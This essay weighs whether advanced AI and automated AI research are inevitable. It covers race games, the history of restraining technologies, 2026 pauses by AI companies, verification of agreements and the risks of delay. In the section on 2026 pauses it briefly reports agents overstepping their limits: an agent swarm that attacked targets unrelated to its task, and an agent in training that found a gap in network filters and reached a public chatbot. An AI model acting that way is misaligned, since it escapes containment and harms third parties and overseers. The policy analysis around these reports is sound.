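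For AI, much of this preparation is still missing. In a statement published by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their request suggests that they don't yet have these tools.

An automatic threshold also brings back Collingridge's dilemma, since officials have to know in advance what to measure. Choosing what to measure may be easier for self-improving AI than for AI's effects on society, because researchers have proposed specific warning signs, such as shorter generation times. But officials would need regular access to company data, much of which is secret.

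## Whether competition makes the transition inevitable

Tools for slowing AI research are useful only if someone is willing to use them. Vinge thought nobody would be, because the competitive advantage of automation is too great. His argument has four premises:

1. The technology is possible.
2. Whoever builds it gains a large advantage over those who do not.
3. Several actors can build it.
4. None of them can bind the others to hold back.

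If all four are true, an actor that holds back only gives a rival the advantage, and someone will build the technology whatever any one actor decides. This doesn't show that the transition is inevitable, because it leaves open what would happen if all the actors decided together. Even if the technology is built, people might still manage it.

Competition has little effect on whether the technology is possible. Rivals can spend more on research, but they can't change how hard the remaining ideas are to find, and estimates of the returns to AI research are compatible with either an intelligence explosion or none. Competition matters for the other three premises.

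### Simultaneous invention

People who think technology follows a fixed course often point out that inventors working independently tend to arrive at the same thing at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, in which at least six men claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors," Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

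The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently, and that those made only once need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators are concentrating on the problem. Funders and governments have some control over the second condition, since they influence what researchers work on.

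Examples of independent discovery don't show how common it is. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that counted cases and found that about 2–3% of scientific papers report something that another paper reported independently. At most about 0.02% of American patent applications led to a formal ruling on who had invented something first. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years is 54–67%.

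However, important ideas attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. An idea with a 10% chance of rediscovery each year has only a 12% chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years. Clancy concludes that ideas usually have a backup discoverer if people can see in advance that they will matter, but often have none if their importance becomes clear only later. People can clearly see in advance that advanced AI will matter, so one company giving up would probably not delay it much. But the importance of some insights needed to build it may become clear only later.

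This evidence shows what happens when one inventor drops out, not when everyone holds back. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The telephone evidently did not depend on Bell, but both men were trying to invent it and no government was trying to stop them. Bell's company and Western Union, which had bought Gray's rights, fought over the invention until 1879, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), and Bell won. Control of an invention may therefore be uncertain even if the invention is certain to come.

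### From eventual completion to a fixed course

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general claim, the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that unless scientific and technological research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people kept doing research in general but permanently avoided one important branch.

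Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, so it would still be true if a capability were delayed by a thousand years or arrived after the technology needed to make it safe. Bostrom has argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be pointless if the order in which they arrive were fixed. Someone can therefore accept the conjecture and still think that people could prevent an intelligence explosion this century.

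In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom. They think AI will likewise end up automating virtually all human work, even if people delay it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can learn to do jobs.

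Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof of inevitability would require re-running history and getting the same result each time. Comparing isolated civilizations is the closest available substitute. Barnett and his co-authors point out that the Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency and professional armies, although the two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

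But the match is only approximate. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) notes that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draft animals, but a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. The timing also differed greatly. The Aztecs had no iron tools, which had been common in much of Eurasia for about two thousand years. A gap that long suggests that even if the general direction of technology is fixed, its timing can vary widely.

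A single society can also neglect a valuable technology for years. Grace (2022) gives the example of penicillin in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace thinks people often treat any economic pressure as if it were infinitely strong.

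The Mechanize founders accept that people have restricted some technologies, but argue that these had good substitutes or would have taken decades to produce benefits. They write that restraint fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people gave up was not advantageous enough. His complaint is fair about their explanations of past cases, but less fair about AI, because they have said in advance that its advantage will be overwhelming. If governments banned AI that replaces workers and the ban held for 50 years while such AI was cheap and easy to build, that would be strong evidence against their claim.

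The founders concede that people can delay or regulate a technology, which leaves a bigger gap in their argument. Delaying full automation by 20 years would give institutions 20 more years to prepare, and the outcome might be very different even if every job were eventually automated.

### How competition selects technologies

An old argument against technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change more than people do, is that technology only opens a door. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". On his account, this competition leads societies to adopt technologies they might not have chosen.

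When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours can ignore the technology for a while. But eventually the group competes with them for resources, and they must adopt it too or lose out. Defeats can be rare, because people try to predict what will happen if they fall behind. Dafoe compares predicting this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a plane and crashing it.

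Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government brought gunmaking under central control and, by his account, let the technology be forgotten. Historians dispute how far this went. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships to demand trade, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years a new government had taken power, and it set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

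Japan had been able to go its own way because it was an island and hard to invade, so the example supports Dafoe's mechanism but also shows how long its effects can take. Competition can force a technology on everyone only if the technology strengthens the group that adopts it, at least one group chooses to adopt it, that group can put pressure on the others, and no agreement or authority can restrain the competition. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments. He also says that if the world could coordinate, it could limit its use of AI to what was safe, so in his account competition takes away people's choices only while they fail to coordinate.

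The advantage may also come slowly. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military power broadly but after a delay, largely by making the whole economy more productive. If AI works like electricity, a country could wait two years for a treaty without ending up at its rival's mercy, but the same wait could be disastrous if an intelligence explosion gave the leader a decade of progress in one year. People who expect the fastest transition therefore have the most reason both to want restraint and to fear being the only ones who show it.

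It is also unclear who would get the advantage. In an ordinary arms race one side can win, but *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Competition would give people no reason to build a machine that was sure to destroy them, but they might still build it if they underestimated the danger or thought the prize was worth the risk.

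### A race between two players

A simple game shows how the size of that risk changes the argument. Two players, such as companies or countries, each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. Any race, by one player or both, has a probability p of causing a disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 20. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

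| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 − 20p |
| Race | 8 − 20p | 3 − 20p |

If the rival races, racing is better by 3, since the danger exists either way. If the rival holds back, racing still gains 3 but creates a danger with an expected loss of 20p. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does if 20p is less than 3, which means p is below 0.15. As in the argument from competition, both players then race, even though both would be better off if neither did.

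When p is above 0.15, mutual restraint is also stable. At p = 0.3, for example, each player gets 5 if both hold back, and a player who breaks away gets only 2. But mutual racing is still stable, because each player gets −3 if both race, and a player who stops alone gets −6. The players may therefore end up racing even though both prefer mutual restraint.

What each should do then depends on what it expects of the other. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Racing always gains 3, and it adds danger only if the rival would have held back, so its expected cost is 20pq. Holding back is the better choice if

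p × q > 0.15.

At p = 0.3, a player should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. That threshold is 75% at p = 0.2 and 30% at p = 0.5. Inspections that raised each side's confidence from 40% to 60% would end the race at p = 0.3 without changing what either side wants. A reliable penalty of more than 3 for racing would end the race at any value of p.

Players may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks p is 0.05, it will race regardless, and a rival who puts p at 0.3 will race too if it knows this, so the less worried player's estimate determines what both do. Distrust of the rival's intentions also makes racing more likely. If losing the race were worth −5 instead of 0, because the winner would impose its own values, a player at p = 0.3 would need to be about 73% confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 50%, before holding back itself.

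The threshold of 0.15 is specific to this example. It is the gain from racing divided by the loss from disaster, so a loss of 100 would lower it to 0.03. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%, which is between the two thresholds.

Grace's 2022 essay uses a similar game with different numbers. A player loses 1 by building, a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, and everyone loses 10 in a disaster. With no chance of disaster, this is an ordinary arms race. If disaster is certain, nobody has a reason to build, because doing so only adds 1 to the loss. At 50%, each player does best by copying the other, and her payoffs imply that this holds between 45% and 90%. These thresholds are much higher than in the first game, but as the danger grows, both games change from a race that neither side gains by leaving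 into a problem of trust.

Both games also assume that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers cut corners to beat each other, the risk could be higher than with one. In the first game, if joining the race would raise the chance of disaster by more than 15 percentage points, holding back is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to race.

Grace built another model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts no effort into safety. The other player's best response is still to put all its effort into safety. This gives up any chance of winning but gets the rival halfway to a safe system. Grace thinks these models probably aren't very good, and the best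 response would change if the rival ignored the other player's safety work. But they do show that a rival's decision to race isn't enough by itself to justify racing.

### Few companies and fewer chip suppliers

Restraint is harder with more players, because one defector can start the race. Suppose that the first game's payoffs carry over to a larger group, p is 0.3, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. Restraint is then a player's better choice only if it is more than 50% confident that all of its rivals will hold back. It can be 90% confident with one rival, 53% with six, and 48% with seven. The number of actors who can build the technology therefore matters a great deal, and "several" could mean a number on either side of that threshold.

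Few developers currently compete at the frontier of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print them. Anyone who controlled one of these suppliers could limit what many AI developers can build, so it is too strong to say that no one can restrain the others.

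The leading companies are also subject to governments, which can impose rules on all the companies in their own country at once. Competition between governments is more difficult to deal with, especially between the United States and China. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. The same would be true if the roles were reversed.

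Skilled people are scarce too. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, then added half a billion when the researcher refused. Researchers that valuable have some power over what gets built, though they would lose it if AI took over their work.

Control over chips also weakens with time. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued for five years, the same result would need about one hundredth as many chips of the same kind, and many more groups could afford them. Having few suppliers makes restraint easier to enforce for some years, but it would not make a permanent ban enforceable.

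### Who believes it is inevitable, and who benefits

Scholars argued about technological determinism long before anyone applied it to AI companies. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea that technology has escaped human control. He took the loss of control seriously, but attributed much of it to people adopting technologies without asking how they would change political and social life, a habit he later compared to sleepwalking.

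A later generation of historians and sociologists emphasized choice even more. They studied inventions decision by decision and found rival designs, dead ends and inventors who did not know where their work would lead. The bicycle, for example, could have ended up with a different shape. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* similarly argues that refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because of the electric power industry's influence decades ago.

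Dafoe thinks these scholars were right about particular decisions but wrong to dismiss patterns that last for centuries. Someone who studied only how wind makes ripples would miss the Moon's effect on the tides. He also suspects that many stories about alternatives that lost out are overstated, because one option was often better. The refrigerator fits both views, since either design would have given people cold food at home. With AI, the choice between designs could matter much more, for example if one design kept people involved in the research and an equally capable one did not.

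Critics also object that belief in inevitability helps to bring the outcome about. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that some technologies are unavoidable as a threat to democracy and asks what social conditions lead people to hold it. In the two-player game, such a belief could be self-fulfilling at p = 0.3, because both players would race if persuaded that the other almost certainly will. At p = 0.1 they would race anyway. The objection is therefore strongest when the danger is great enough for restraint to be stable.

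Dafoe answers this kind of criticism by arguing that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where competition cancels it out. The game also supports his view, since a player gets the worst result by holding back in the mistaken belief that its rival will do the same. Confidence in a rival's restraint is useful only if something justifies it, such as inspections or a penalty for cheating.

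The people who call AI inevitable may also profit from saying so. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The company's launch statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *You Better Mechanize*, calls its potential market "absurdly large" because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. Its investors include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Drago argues that Mechanize needs talented people to think full automation is coming regardless so that they will help build it, but that anyone who really believed this would not need to do anything.

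The last part of that argument doesn't work. Something certain to happen eventually can still come sooner if people work on it, and the Mechanize founders say openly that they want to hasten automation because they think it will be good. Drago also has a company, Workshop Labs, and favours AI that assists people instead of replacing them. In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant answered a similar charge by saying that the Mechanize founders seemed to have held their views well before they started the company. Another found that Barnett's prediction had hardly changed in two years, but that he had come to view it much more favourably.

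A financial interest in an argument is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the premises are true. People with nothing to gain from the argument have also made it, as Good did in his 1998 note.

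## What past attempts to restrain technologies show

People could have built several useful technologies but didn't, so competition doesn't force people to build everything that gives them an advantage. Most of these technologies, though, offered less of an advantage than AI companies expect from advanced AI. The table compares seven attempts at restraint.

| | Expected advantage | Who could build it | Could others detect a breach? | What stopped or slowed it | For how long |
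|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Moderate, but small for nuclear powers | Most industrial countries | Rarely, since the same equipment makes vaccines | American renunciation, then a treaty | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated until about 1992 |
| Human cloning | Small | Specialist laboratories | Only if someone talked | National bans, disgust, high failure rates in animals | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
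| Gene-edited babies | Small at first, perhaps large later | Fertility clinics with expert help | Only if someone talked | Scientists' norms and national rules | Three years, from a 2015 statement to the first births |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Few countries in 1945, dozens later | Often, since making the fuel takes large plants | Treaty, inspections, alliances | Not before the first bomb, but nine nuclear powers after 80 years |
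| Nuclear power | Moderate | Most rich countries | Easily | Cost, accidents, public opposition | Varies by country |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate until substitutes existed | Any chemical industry | Yes, by measuring the air | Treaty, trade penalties, substitutes | Since 1987, with one large breach |
| Supersonic airliners | Small | A few aircraft makers | Immediately | Noise rules, fuel costs, lost subsidies | American ban over land from 1973 until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |

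### Why some restraints held

The Biological Weapons Convention failed badly because nobody could check whether countries complied. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear ones. The convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, then expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially made vaccines and drugs. Some of its staff assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments suspected a lie but couldn't prove it. They got proof only when scientists began defecting in 1989 and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in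 1992.

Breaches of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, are much easier to find because the chemicals end up in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. It helped that the violators were companies breaking their own government's rules and not, as in the Soviet case, the government itself.

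The Montreal Protocol also changed what countries stood to gain. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, rich members helped pay for poorer ones to switch, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

Nuclear weapons are the closest case to AI in the size of the advantage they give whoever has them. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade other scientists to keep their fission research secret, but a French team published anyway. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. Restraint worked much better at limiting how many countries got the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspections helped, although inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme until after the 1991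 Gulf War.

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally that promised to defend them, so they gave up less by not building their own. Similarly, countries that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals could still make refrigerators. An agreement to limit AI development would probably need something similar, such as a guarantee that countries that hold back will share in the benefits of AI that others develop safely.

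Human cloning offered little benefit and carried a large risk for the child. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only success from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Cloning a person is therefore probably possible, but no one has credibly reported doing it.

Gene editing shows how one person can break a norm. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to create edited babies before researchers had settled the safety questions. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Outsiders learned of the experiment too late to stop it. His example did not start a race, although by 2025 start-ups were raising money to work on editing embryos. A single violation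 could matter much more with AI, because whoever builds a dangerous system can copy it.

Nuclear power and supersonic airliners are weaker evidence of deliberate restraint, because both were expensive. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. Noise rules closed many routes to them, but fuel costs might have kept supersonic travel rare anyway. Germany did make a political choice to give up nuclear power, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

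### Forgotten technologies and useless ones

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and policy, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has worked, because they remember new weapons and failed arms control but rarely hear about machines that nobody built. His examples include a bomb planned by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. Countries undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Maas also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis.

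Some delays had nothing to do with danger. For centuries, people in England did not pursue mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

An opposite bias arises because many abandoned technologies had little value. Teller's bomb would have given a military almost nothing that smaller bombs couldn't. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and costly, and long-range missiles made them largely pointless. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable, but warns against assuming this whenever a country gave up a technology. Both biases are hard to correct because nobody finds out how useful an unbuilt technology would have been.

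The reasons for restraint are often uncertain too. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine. Poor batteries are at least as good an explanation, and if they were the main cause, the case is weak evidence that people can choose between technologies.

Secret breaches can make restraint look more successful than it was. Someone surveying arms control in 1985 could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, even though the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme at the time.

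If only one in ten of Maas's 160 cases involved a technology that was feasible, valuable and deliberately given up, there would still be 16 counterexamples to the claim that people build whatever gives them an advantage. But we couldn't estimate the chance that restraint works without also knowing how many attempts failed.

Maas thinks AI is harder to restrain than most of his cases. Restraint by a single country or organization was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, brought in no revenue during development, was controlled by one institution or was disliked by the public. AI companies already earn billions from each generation of models. But public aversion to AI may have grown since he wrote in 2022, given the opposition to data centres across the United States.

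### What AI companies held back in 2026

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026 without a law or treaty requiring it. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was so good at hacking that they needed time to secure their software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The restriction on models this capable ended about two months later, in June, when the company released Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Fable 5 as the first public model in the Mythos class.

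Defenders therefore got a useful head start on attackers. But Anthropic had limited only who could use a finished model. It could still train the next one, and its rivals could release their own.

OpenAI's pauses went further because they affected training. In July a swarm of its agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously capable at hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated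 would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The second pause also followed a containment failure. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company now trains its leading models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

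Customers barely noticed OpenAI's pause in training because ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The report adds that OpenAI planned to start a new training run instead of resuming the one it had stopped. It also says that Anthropic froze some of its own training environments after similar incidents and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability.

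These decisions are evidence that a company in a race can sometimes slow down alone, but they don't show that one would give up its lead. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 131 days, a company that made no progress for 25 days would end up only about 12% behind where it would have been. OpenAI lost less than that, because some work continued. OpenAI was also waiting for a repair both times, and waiting for a solution that nobody has found yet would be a much harder test.

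### Proposals to pace the frontier

Many people at leading AI companies want a way for the companies to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking for tools to do this, has 1,386 signatories from these companies.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

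Amodei's plan would slow the improvement of AI models without halting it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI systems behave as intended. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the danger. A useful test for any delay is whether people have something worth doing with the extra time.

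OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports pacing. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh, since OpenAI presented the proposal as a starting point, but the proposal can't restrain any company until the thresholds are set.

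The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". These steps could help outsiders learn about problems, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

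### Chips and the Manchester Compact

Export controls limit access to a technology, but only for some countries. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened the rules at some times and loosened them at others. The controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers but don't limit how fast American developers can build. Speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic partly credits the controls for the democracies' lead in computing power. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese rivals are weaker, but the claim that chips are controllable is plausible because so few companies can make them.

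The controls could make the race as a whole easier or harder to slow. A larger lead might allow American companies to slow down without being overtaken, but the controls might also convince China that any later proposal for joint limits is another attempt to hold it back.

Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four guardrails are:

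- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The proposal sets no limit on speed or capability, but a strict version of the first guardrail might amount to one. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If developers had to prove, before training such systems, that people could step in, they might have to wait.

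For now, the compact doesn't restrain anyone. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China and usually acts by consensus. In October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

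### How others could check an agreement

AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons but harder to monitor than ozone-depleting chemicals. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. Sales records from a handful of suppliers would help them estimate the number. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off enough heat for satellites to detect.

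Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout its September pause, so someone watching only the electricity meters might not have known that it had stopped training its best models.

That is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). With enough access, embedded evaluators could see whether a company had started a training run it had promised not to. But a team inside one company can't find a secret data centre elsewhere, and the public learns only what the company allows the team to publish. Governments that distrust each other would also want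 their own inspectors, who might learn valuable secrets. Researchers have proposed devices that would report how much computing a chip has done without revealing the model, but these are largely untested.

A rule is easier to check if it requires something specific. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. An inspector can check whether this documentation exists much more easily than they can judge whether AI progress is too fast, although someone still has to judge whether its argument is sound.

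Inspections would also have to work quickly. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for 17 years. Inspectors with a 10% chance of catching a violation each year would have an 83% chance of catching one that lasted that long. In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, automated research takes 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. The same inspectors would have only a 14% chance of catching a secret project before then. To have an 83% chance, they would need a 10% chance of catching it each month.

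A secret project would also become easier to hide. Suppose that inspectors can find any site with at least 10,000 chips, and that a dangerous training run takes 100,000. If software keeps improving at the rate Tadepalli estimates, the run would fit on 10,000 chips after about two and a half years. The agreement would have to lower its thresholds regularly, and inspectors would have to monitor many more sites.

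### Delay, steering and permanent bans

These cases refute the general rule that people will build whatever they can. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, and nobody has credibly reported a human clone three decades after Dolly. The cases do not refute the narrower claim that people cannot resist a technology with an overwhelming advantage. Only nuclear weapons come close to testing that claim, and the result is mixed, because nobody prevented the first bomb but most countries that could have followed held back. Anyone who thinks AI is inevitable therefore has to show why it would be an exception. The size of its advantage is a serious reason to think it would be, but not proof.

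The evidence that a permanent ban on advanced AI would last is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for 51 years, and one of its most powerful members violated it for a third of that time. A permanent ban would also have to survive every change of government and every development that makes cheating easier. If a ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting fifty and a 13% chance of lasting a century. Delay is a more modest aim, because it only has to last until people have made the technology safer or prepared for it.

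Steering a technology towards safer forms also has a good record. People kept using refrigerators after the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were phased out. Regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, while many countries still banned the creation of gene-edited babies. The same approach is harder with AI, because one model can help a hospital, a hacker and an AI researcher. But companies could keep people in charge of AI research while hospitals and businesses use the models it produces.

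Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is less than the three years for which scientists' norms held back gene-edited babies. But AI companies would have to give up far more during that time than fertility clinics did.

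## Weighing the benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Delaying AI by a year or two could save humanity if researchers used the time to make it safe, but it could also mean another year or two of deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh these possibilities, and their answers range from accepting almost any risk of catastrophe to accepting almost none.

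### The choice of comparison

Whether a fast, uncontrolled transition would be good depends on the alternative, which could be no transition, a slower one, or the same one later. A simple model in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how much this matters. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, he expects it to give people the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, which works out at about 1,400 years. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year.

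| Choice | Expected remaining years of life per person |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 |
| Launch now | 700 |
| Launch after about nine years | 910 |

Launching superintelligence now looks much better than never launching it, but worse than waiting nine years. So someone who opposes a launch today only has to show that some available alternative would be better, not that a world without superintelligence would be.

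A slower transition is also different from a later one. If progress is slow, people can get used to weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrive. A pause might not give them that chance because, as Bostrom points out, chips and algorithms could keep improving during it and AI could advance suddenly when it ends. Having no transition isn't safe either, because people would still die of disease and old age and could still start a nuclear war.

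### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year of use is worthwhile if

g > δ × v(c).

Here g is the extra growth, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and once v reaches 10 they should stop taking the risk.

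How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never pass a ceiling.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
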